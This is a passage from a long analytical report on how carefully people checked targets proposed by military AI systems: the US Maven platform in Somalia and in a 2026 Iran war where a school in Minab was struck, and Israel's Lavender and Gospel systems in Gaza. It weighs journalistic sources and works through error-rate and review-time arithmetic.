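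Even staff who have not been ordered to use Maven have fewer alternatives to it. It has replaced several older systems, and the Army plans to use it to automate tasks soldiers did in an earlier command-post program. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own place in the budget and make it harder to abandon. In August an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was still evaluating "programmatic options". The Pentagon had also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access.

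Parts of Maven can remain voluntary even when using the platform is mandatory. The Marines' reporting order does not require anyone to accept a yellow box or ask a language model for a plan. Login totals will become less and less useful for measuring how willingly people use the AI, so the Pentagon would have to count how many users open each optional function and how often they reject its suggestions.

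### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use. It looked at alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

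| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the death rate had stayed at 0.39 per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher death rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. If about 9 of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the next 153 harmed civilians, chance alone would produce a gap that large at least a quarter of the time.

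Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes by finding more targets, and to the increase in deaths per strike by marking the wrong people. But shortly before Maven arrived, the US government designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and relaxed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

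A strike in April 2018 shows how this could happen. An American task force working under the relaxed rules watched live video of a pickup truck in Somalia and recorded each adult male who got in. It then mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for a man and killed them, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). The Pentagon's own inquiry described those involved as confused and some as inexperienced.

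The software's disconnection also weakens any claim that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi's comparison begins when the software arrived rather than when operators began using it. The software could not have marked the wrong person while it was disconnected, and the published accounts do not give the date operators reconnected it or the strikes in which they used it.

Suppose Maven was connected for 30 of the 153 strikes and the other 123 killed civilians at the old rate. To account for all 19 additional deaths, the 30 strikes would have to have killed about 31 civilians, or 2.6 times the old rate. This is possible, but it would mean Maven did much more harm per strike than the overall rise from 0.39 to 0.52 implies. If Maven supported fewer than 30 strikes, the harm in each would have to have been greater still.

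The Intercept, which published the investigation jointly with Airwars, acknowledges these other factors and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend. It is a fair reply to Maven's advocates, who claim that better detection protects civilians. But if the looser rules caused the increase, the data would not be evidence against that claim.

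During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR, writes that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

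If this account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and people mistakenly treated it as hostile. A more accurate detector would also have found the vehicle, so Maven's accuracy figures are a poor guide to this kind of harm, which depends on what people conclude from a correct detection.

Determining how often Maven played a part in strikes like this one would require records of whether the software was connected, what it marked, and what the people in charge knew from other sources. The military may not have these records. In March 2026, Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a strike in Iraq two years earlier that had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. A military spokesperson replied that the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

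## Did Israeli officers approve AI-generated targets without checking them?

Some Israeli officers probably checked AI-generated targets very little in the early part of the war in Gaza, and most of the evidence suggests that their superiors had told them, or at least allowed them, to work that way. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Hamas attack on southern Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced that a system called the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. The dispute is over how carefully officers checked the targets produced by the Gospel and a second system, Lavender.

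### Where people entered the process

The IDF used the Gospel for fixed targets such as buildings and Lavender to help build profiles of people, according to Sylvia (2025). The most detailed description of both is in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that NZ Herald reprinted.

The Gospel combines the output of hundreds of algorithms. One of them might compare years of satellite photographs of a field and find small changes that suggest a buried rocket launcher. The software then proposes coordinates. An intelligence analyst checks the proposal, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a list of places the air force may strike. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a military lawyer reviewed it.

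Lavender is a machine-learning system that scores people in Gaza by how closely they match patterns in data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises a person's score, as does frequently changing phone numbers or addresses. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target. An analyst is then supposed to check the person, and other software reports when he is at home. An officer estimates how many bystanders a strike would kill, then decides whether to strike.

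According to the Post, Lavender's estimates fed into the Gospel, which analysts could search. So when a witness refers to "the machine", it is often unclear which system they mean.

### What the officers told +972

The accusation that Israeli officers approved AI-generated targets without checking them rests mainly on *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. The article draws on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

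The officers said that in earlier wars the IDF bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October 2023 the IDF decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members and could not investigate tens of thousands of people in the old way.

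According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. Staff had to check only that the target was a man, because the army believed the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B., a senior officer, said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He called himself "a stamp of approval" with "zero added value as a human".

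The check could have changed the outcome for a woman, but it was rubber-stamping for a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women, but eight of the remaining 98 people are still wrongly marked.

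Staff also estimated harm to bystanders before a strike, but this could not show whether the target was a militant. The estimates could also be crude. One soldier told the Post that for a campaign against about 50 buildings, his unit estimated how many residents were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. If the software put a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less, it showed a green light and the case went to a commander. This method did not account for children without phones or phones with flat batteries.

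The officers' claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Who told +972 Magazine | What the Post reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 seconds per target | B., about his own work | Vetting took from three minutes to five hours |
| The only check was that the target was male | B. and an unstated number of others | One person said this was so "at certain times" |
| The IDF relaxed the rules on evidence | An unstated number of officers | Two people said Lavender's predictions needed one piece of human intelligence instead of two |
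| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | No figure |
| The IDF accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers | About 15, according to a human rights group citing soldiers' testimony |

The best-known figure, 20 seconds, has the weakest support because it comes from one man describing his own habits. More people described officers checking only whether a target was male. This matters more than the time spent, because even a longer check of that kind would not establish whether the man was a militant.

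Many outlets repeated these claims, but this adds little evidence. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* and Ynetnews then summarised the Guardian's story. The officers had a good reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Sophia Goodfriend offers more independent support in the London Review of Books, where she writes that her own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender and the Gospel, although officers could have used these systems widely and still reviewed the targets carefully.

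The six officers also disagreed about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it was nearly over when the army gave its blanket approval, so the approval may have affected few strikes. Another said the IDF started tracking everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later, around the time Israeli brigades entered Gaza. On that account, the approval could have affected thousands. Without knowing which officer is right, it is hard to say how many people died because of the relaxed checks.

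The evidence about the Gospel is thinner. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 +972 Magazine article that drew on seven current and former intelligence sources, quotes a former officer as saying that a human eye would go over each target but "need not spend a lot of time". Someone who had worked in the IDF's targeting division said that staff had no time to examine targets in depth and felt they were judged by how many they produced. These comments suggest hurried work, but neither source describes a check as minimal as confirming that a target is male.

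### How good was a system that was right 90 per cent of the time?

According to +972's sources, the army approved Lavender after analysts manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. If the sample contained 400 people, chance could easily have made that figure about three percentage points too high or too low. The bigger problem is that the figure may not have applied to the people the air force bombed later.

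B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score required for an attack. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. If officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants, the accuracy of the whole list falls to 76 per cent and the number of people marked in error rises from 2,000 to 8,800. Officers could not have detected this drop in accuracy from the original sample.

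The published numbers also suggest that Lavender's accuracy fell below 90 per cent when its list was longest. According to B., the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. +972 Magazine had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender found all of them, about 7,000 people on its list, or 19 per cent, would not have belonged to Hamas. Some of the 7,000 would have been members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, so the error rate could have been lower than 19 per cent. But Lavender is unlikely to have found every Hamas member, so the rate could also have been higher.

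It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the analysts who checked the sample used the term as loosely, some of the 90 per cent were civilians. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

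### The military's denial

The IDF rejects much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it said it had no AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. In another statement, the IDF said that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that its rules do not allow technology to replace a person in identifying targets.

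The claim that Lavender made no predictions is hard to believe. In 2023, before the war, the head of the IDF's data science and AI centre lectured at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides, he said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. Three people familiar with the IDF's systems also told the Post that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants.

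The claim that the rules required human review is more credible, but it does not show how well officers followed them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the IDF's and +972's accounts "at least partially consonant", because in both, software collects the information and a person then approves the target. The accounts differ on what the person did before approving and on what the rules required. The IDF describes standing directives that required independent analysis, while +972's sources describe a wartime permission to skip it. These descriptions could both be true if commanders made exceptions to the written procedures.

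### Was the seconds-long review a mistake in the reporting?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) discuss the dispute in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to AI advice. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted as part of Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's investigation for this reading and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

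The Post's evidence supports the footnote's claim that B.'s 20 seconds was not the general rule. Three minutes is nine times as long, and five hours is long enough for a serious investigation. But the footnote goes too far if it means that hardly anyone approved targets as quickly as B. did. An intelligence officer told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the IDF's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at the start of the war "they cut the work in half", which he thought acceptable in wartime, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

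Its point about confidence levels is stronger, and +972's own sources support it. They described officers choosing a threshold and lowering it when superiors shouted for more targets. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. But he warned against jumping to conclusions, since the IDF had given outsiders no independent access to the system.

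However, thresholds and review times are compatible explanations. A commander who accepts a lower score will send analysts more targets, and a larger share of them will be mistakes. Analysts will then have less time to check each target, even though careful checking will be more valuable.

The IDF had people who could check the targets. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed its "target factory" around the clock in the early days of the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day. Checking the 37,000 people Lavender marked would have taken them about 15 days at an hour per person. At 20 seconds per person, it would have taken about 206 hours of work, less than a tenth of what they had in one day. These figures are rough, because some of the 300 had other jobs and all of them also had to handle the Gospel's targets. An Israeli intelligence officer said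 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to a Middle East Eye report that The Conversation relays. That may have been true at the speed commanders wanted, but review was probably feasible if they were willing to wait a few weeks.

### Automation bias or orders?

An officer who approves each name on a list in 20 seconds could be showing automation bias, if she has come to trust the software and no longer opens the files as her orders require. Another officer could take the same 20 seconds because his superiors have told him to accept the list and check only that each target is male. He would open the files if he could, and he may privately think the software is poor. Training in scepticism might help the first officer, but the second would need different orders.

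*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. Each probably played some part, but most of the testimony points to orders and pressure. The officers said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's decision as an order. B. described the male-only check as a protocol, and two people told the Post about a change in the evidence rule. Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance on decision aids to human error unless procedures instruct operators to accept recommendations uncritically. If +972's sources are right, the IDF had such a procedure.

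B.'s working day also fits this explanation. He checked "dozens" of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Even 60 targets would have taken only 20 minutes at that rate, and spending five minutes on each would have taken five hours. He may have had other duties, but it seems unlikely that he kept the checks to 20 seconds for lack of time. More likely, the protocol didn't require anything that took longer.

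Some of the evidence fits automation bias. B. said that Lavender had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The soldiers in the Gaza division who attacked without corroboration may have broken the rule that still required one piece of human intelligence. The Post's source called them poorly trained. If nobody told them to skip the check, they resemble the first officer.

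Pressure from superiors also influenced some decisions that officers made at their own discretion. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He had learned that his superiors wanted more strikes, and he had the authority to provide them. He was not obeying a specific order, and he did not say that he trusted the software, so neither a review of written orders nor a test of his trust in Lavender would have revealed this pressure.

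Commanders higher up could hardly have shown automation bias in the usual sense if they did not know that a recommendation was automated. According to a former senior official, reports to senior leaders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's, and even the person who prepared the report might not have known which were which. A commander who wanted to check Lavender's recommendations more carefully would therefore not have known which names to question.

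But the commanders who wrote the policy may have trusted the technology too much. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that championed these systems, had argued in a book that AI should remove the "human bottleneck" in producing and approving targets. Former commanders worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit, and an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. If too much trust did shape the policy, the misuse happened when commanders decided what analysts no longer had to check, and analysts who obeyed were carrying out the commanders' mistake.

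Commanders may also have understood the error rate and accepted it. One officer defended this choice, saying that a junior militant was not worth spending time on and that he was willing to live with the margin of error. By the earlier calculation, if a check takes an hour and one target in ten is wrong, skipping checks makes sense only if preventing a wrong strike is worth less than ten hours of an analyst's time. Very few people would put so low a value on an innocent man's life, let alone the lives of his family, who were often at home with him.

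The check can also delay strikes on real militants, who may kill Israeli soldiers in the meantime. But the officers said junior militants were unimportant, and one called them "garbage targets". Another, C., said that if officers called off an attack they moved on to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting. If he is right, taking longer to check each name would have made very little difference to the army. B., however, said they ran out of targets quickly. Both may be right, if many people were on the list but few had a high enough score and were at home on a given night.

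### Checking first and trusting later

B. said that he and his colleagues in the IDF checked Lavender's results at first and stopped after finding that they were usually right. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS in a similar way. The officers had a better basis for trust than Patriot crews did, because the Army had told those crews little about the Patriot's failures in testing. Checking a random sample is also a better way to estimate accuracy than relying on the successes people happen to remember.

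However, the sample could justify trust only in the list as a whole. It gave officers no way to tell which names were wrong, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call resolution. One of +972's sources described the official attitude, saying that mistakes were "treated statistically", so staff who did not know whether the machine was right about a person could still assume that it was statistically fine.

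Officers who check only that a target is male also stop learning about most of the software's mistakes. A pilot notices if Auto GCAS pulls up when there was no danger, but an analyst may never find out that the man in a bombed house had borrowed someone else's phone. Lavender was probably becoming less accurate too, because people in Gaza were swapping phones and losing contact with their families, and officers were lowering the threshold for marking someone as a target.

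Continued sampling would have caught much of this. Checking a random 5 per cent of the 37,000 names for an hour each would have taken 1,850 hours, less than a day's work for the target factory. If the error rate had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, even a sample of 100 would probably have shown it. Sampling would not have saved wrongly marked people outside the sample, but commanders would have learned from it that their permission was based on an outdated figure. The published testimony does not make clear whether the IDF repeated its check after approving Lavender.

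### Which records would settle it

The most useful documents would be the order that approved Lavender's lists, if a written one exists, and every later change to the threshold and the rules on evidence. An order to check only that targets were male would confirm that the officers were following policy. If the written rules always required an independent examination, investigators would have to find out whether commanders had given spoken orders that contradicted the rules or officers had ignored both the rules and their commanders.

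Computer logs could help distinguish these two explanations. If an order caused the quick approvals, refusals should have dropped suddenly around the day it took effect, and by a similar amount for most officers. If automation bias caused them, refusals would more likely have declined gradually, with large differences between officers on the same shift. For example, one analyst's refusals might fall from ten names in 100 to six a week later and two the week after that, while the analyst beside her still refused ten. The logs would also need to record which files each analyst opened, because an analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds may have spent an hour on the same man the day before.

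Personnel records would show what the IDF punished and rewarded. A reprimand for approving too few targets would be strong evidence of pressure from above, while disciplinary action for skipping a required check would support the IDF's account. To learn how many mistakes got through, investigators would also need the original sample, the threshold at the time, and an independent way to establish who the dead were. Even full access may leave gaps, because reports that did not record whether a finding came from an algorithm cannot show which strikes began with one.

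## Were Maven's targets checked in the 2026 war with Iran?

People approved the targets that American forces struck in Iran, but most of what outsiders know about how careful the checks were comes from one mistaken strike. On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. American targeting records still listed the site as a naval facility. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings, so the public knows them mainly through officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

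### A thousand targets in a day

The war began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Counts for the first month differ. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave a figure of 11,000 by the 32nd day. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) gives 13,000, which may include Israeli strikes.

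Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which 21 people working eight-hour shifts could do in a day. According to The New Indian Express, the planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days after talks with Iran collapsed. If they had five days, 25 people working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on each target.

The number of targets therefore did not rule out careful checking, but finding enough qualified people may have been hard as a result. If six specialists each spent an hour on every target, the job would have needed 150 specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, has called targeting a moribund career field. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

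After the first day, the number of targets fell to an average of about 330 to 400 a day for the rest of the month. At that rate, three reviewers working round the clock could have spent ten minutes on each target.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person with the technology did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the earlier planners would have spent 50 to 100 hours on each target. One person working twelve hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each.

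Sankar's company sells the software, and he may have meant planning the strikes rather than checking the intelligence behind them. Five minutes could be enough to choose a bomb, but it is very little time to find out what people now use a building for, so somebody else would have had to do that.

### Old lists and new targets

The US military prepares lists of "deliberate" targets, such as bases and headquarters, long before a war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that analysts compiled the list for Iran over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise such lists. During a war, forces also strike targets they have just found, such as a missile launcher on a road. Albergotti reports that military AI is mostly designed to help with these unknown or moving targets.

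A newly found launcher and a building on an old list need different checks. When software marks a launcher in a drone video, an analyst can watch the video to decide whether it is one. This check is worth making because human analysts identify objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with Maven's 60, according to Military Times. A building is easy to identify, but the analyst has to find out who is inside, and a photograph from several years ago will not show that.

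Nobody has published how many of the first day's targets came from the old lists. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. But generating coordinates could mean finding a new target or preparing a listed one for attack. Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven*, told Democracy Now! that the first day's thousand strikes were "not exclusively down to AI". Since American planners had prepared for decades and wanted to cripple Iran's forces at once, most of the targets probably came from the lists.

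The school in Minab was on a list, but Maven also recommended it.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy. A wall separating it from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Military Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, play markings and a football pitch. The school could also have been found online, as Reuters showed in an investigation that The Business Standard republished as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

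Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, while pupils were in class. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cite reports of at least 175 dead.

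Within two weeks, American officials were blaming old data and told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. A week later, former officials told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault, not AI. They thought AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. But much of what they described was how targeting normally works, and they could not say whether anyone had asked for such a comparison in Minab.

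In June, Bloomberg reported that one analyst had noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The analyst's notes were in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the people choosing targets never saw them. According to The Decoder, that database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

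Planners could have sent the missiles to the same place without AI if they had used a paper list with the same wrong entry. The later accounts are more relevant to how people rely on Maven, because they describe what happened after the wrong entry reached it.

### Who could have caught the mistake

The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is another Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A "kill chain" is the series of steps from identifying a target to attacking it. Officials involved in the inquiry said the strike resulted from many small decisions and that the military had missed several chances to prevent it.

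The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

| Possible check | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
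| Reading the analyst's remarks from 2019 | They never reached the main database | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
| Re-verifying old intelligence after an alert | Officials ignored the alerts | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
| Formal vetting of the intelligence, which is optional | Unclear whether Centcom did it | The Decoder, summarising the June report |
| Comparing new satellite images with old ones | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Military experts, to Albergotti |
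| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Did not happen | Officials in the inquiry, to Bloomberg |

A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip formal vetting for the first day of a new campaign. If US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, did vet the site, it missed a school that had its own website.

The civilian-harm specialists would have mapped who lived and worked around the target and looked for less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams of such specialists, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Over five eight-hour days, ten people could have spent 24 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent 2.4. Centcom had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

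Many other people handled the target. The kill chain has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express reported that investigators found confidence in the target's classification as a military site stayed high throughout.

Such a long chain of reviewers offers much less protection if they all depend on the same information. Suppose five people review a target and each has an even chance of noticing that its classification is wrong. If they look at different evidence, all five will miss the mistake only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all read the same database entry, they will probably all make the same mistake, and the fifth reviewer adds almost nothing. The second Patriot battery that reported a missile in 2003 may have given its commanders similar false reassurance.

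### Expecting Maven to notice

Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. An officer who accepted this recommendation accepted both that the site was worth hitting early and that it was a military site. Maven may have helped to establish the first claim by ranking the targets, but the second came from the database.

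Some Centcom staff apparently thought Maven had checked the second claim as well. Officials told Bloomberg that these staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. When Maven flagged nothing, they could have taken this as a sign that the intelligence was sound, which would be an error of omission caused by automation bias.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may describe its contract well, but two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users often develop a different understanding of what such tools do. An officer preparing a strike has probably never read the contract, and the Army was still developing its standard Maven course after the war began.

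The officials didn't know why staff had expected Maven to find stale intelligence, but CNN's report suggests one possible reason. If the software for developing targets did produce such alerts, staff might have assumed that any old entry would come with a warning. The published accounts don't identify that software as Maven, and it may have been a separate program.

CNN's sources say that people ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's say that people trusted the absence of warnings. Both could have happened to the same target. For example, someone developing the target list might have dismissed an alert about the age of the Minab entry. A planner who later saw the site in Maven with no alert attached would have thought that nobody had found anything wrong with it.

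Alerts about old intelligence may also have been so common that staff stopped paying attention to them. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 targets in Iran had such alerts and six of those had become civilian sites. Re-verifying all 600 at an hour each would take 100 hours for each civilian site found. That is a lot of work for staff in a hurry, but one of the six sites could be a school full of people.

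Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already caught some anomalies. This supports the former officials' view that software could have prevented the strike. The feature may also make staff even less careful when Maven flags nothing.

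### Bad data, rubber-stamping or both?

The evidence for bad data is strong. Satellite images show the walls and the playground, and several sets of officials have separately blamed outdated intelligence. The claims about Maven's recommendation, over-reliance and the ignored alerts all come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's main sources took part in the inquiry, so they are better placed to know than the former officials who spoke in March. Many later articles about Maven's role, including those in EconoTimes and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeat Bloomberg's account and add little support.

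Some commentators also have an interest in what gets blamed. Military officials who blame over-reliance on Maven draw attention away from their own failure to update the database, while Palantir would rather blame the database.

Whether the approvals were rubber-stamping depends on what each reviewer could have discovered. A lawyer who read a file describing a naval facility might have objected to the size of the warhead or to houses nearby. But the file could not have shown the lawyer that the building was a school, so even an hour-long review of it would not have caught this mistake. An imagery specialist had a better chance of catching it, because recent satellite images existed. If she studied the images and misread them, her check failed, but she was rubber-stamping only if she approved the target without looking at them.

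If CNN's sources are right, the ignored alerts would be the clearest evidence of rubber-stamping, because whoever dismissed them had a specific reason to doubt the intelligence and a way to check it. The sources say the decision was made for expediency. That is closer to the orders Israeli officers described for Lavender than to automation bias, since someone who dismisses a computer's warning to save time is not trusting the computer too much.

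The strike on Minab therefore probably involved both bad data and inadequate checks. Any database with thousands of entries will contain errors, and checks are meant to catch them. In September the UN mission reached a harsher conclusion, saying that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

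The strike on the school in Minab cannot show how well staff checked the other thousand targets, because it drew close scrutiny only after so many children died. A strike on a disused warehouse that the same database wrongly listed as in use might have raised no questions.

### Could people keep up?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, says that people keep the final authority over what to strike and when. Pentagon policy also requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision on Minab. These statements are probably true, but they do not show that anyone checked the target properly, because a person who rubber-stamps a target also makes the final decision.

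Critics argue that people can no longer keep up with the software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he didn't say how much time they have. Defense One argued in March that the strike showed Maven passing targets along faster than people could validate them. Cooper has praised the same speed, saying AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

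Minab does not fit the critics' argument well, because the military had about a decade to notice the wall. Analysts who reviewed the building without wartime time pressure did not correct its database entry either. A slower campaign using the same database might well have hit the school too.

But the lack of time could still have mattered when the targets were finalised. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time for that work. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list preparation that had taken hours in past wars. People who spend hours on a list sometimes notice things that no procedure requires them to look for, such as a football pitch beside a naval headquarters. When the work takes minutes, they lose that chance unless someone adds a check. By the earlier calculation, Centcom could have added one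 by assigning 25 people for a week.

Centcom could also have postponed strikes on the targets it was least sure about. A school would still be there the next day, so waiting to look at a new photograph would have done little harm if the site was unimportant. But Centcom thought the site mattered, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on its target list and the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. A reviewer who asked for more time was therefore asking to leave what planners believed was an enemy headquarters standing on the first day.

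*هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, reports two further criticisms. Joseph Chapa, who works on applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, points out that armies use these systems to decide faster, but checking the systems' output slows the decisions down. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council, worries that machines influence decisions before those decisions reach a person. For instance, a commander who receives a ranked list of 1,000 targets may argue about the order of the first 20 and never ask why number 612 is there.

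In another incident, someone did catch the mistake in time. The Wattan summary cites a September CNN report that AI-generated intelligence had led the US to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake became clear only after the US had moved forces to compel an inspection, and one source said the incident nearly started a war. There is much more time to reconsider while intercepting a ship than after launching a cruise missile at a building.

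### The unpublished inquiry

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military has been slow to do this publicly for the Minab strike. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead the investigation. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September the main inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, officials told Bloomberg.

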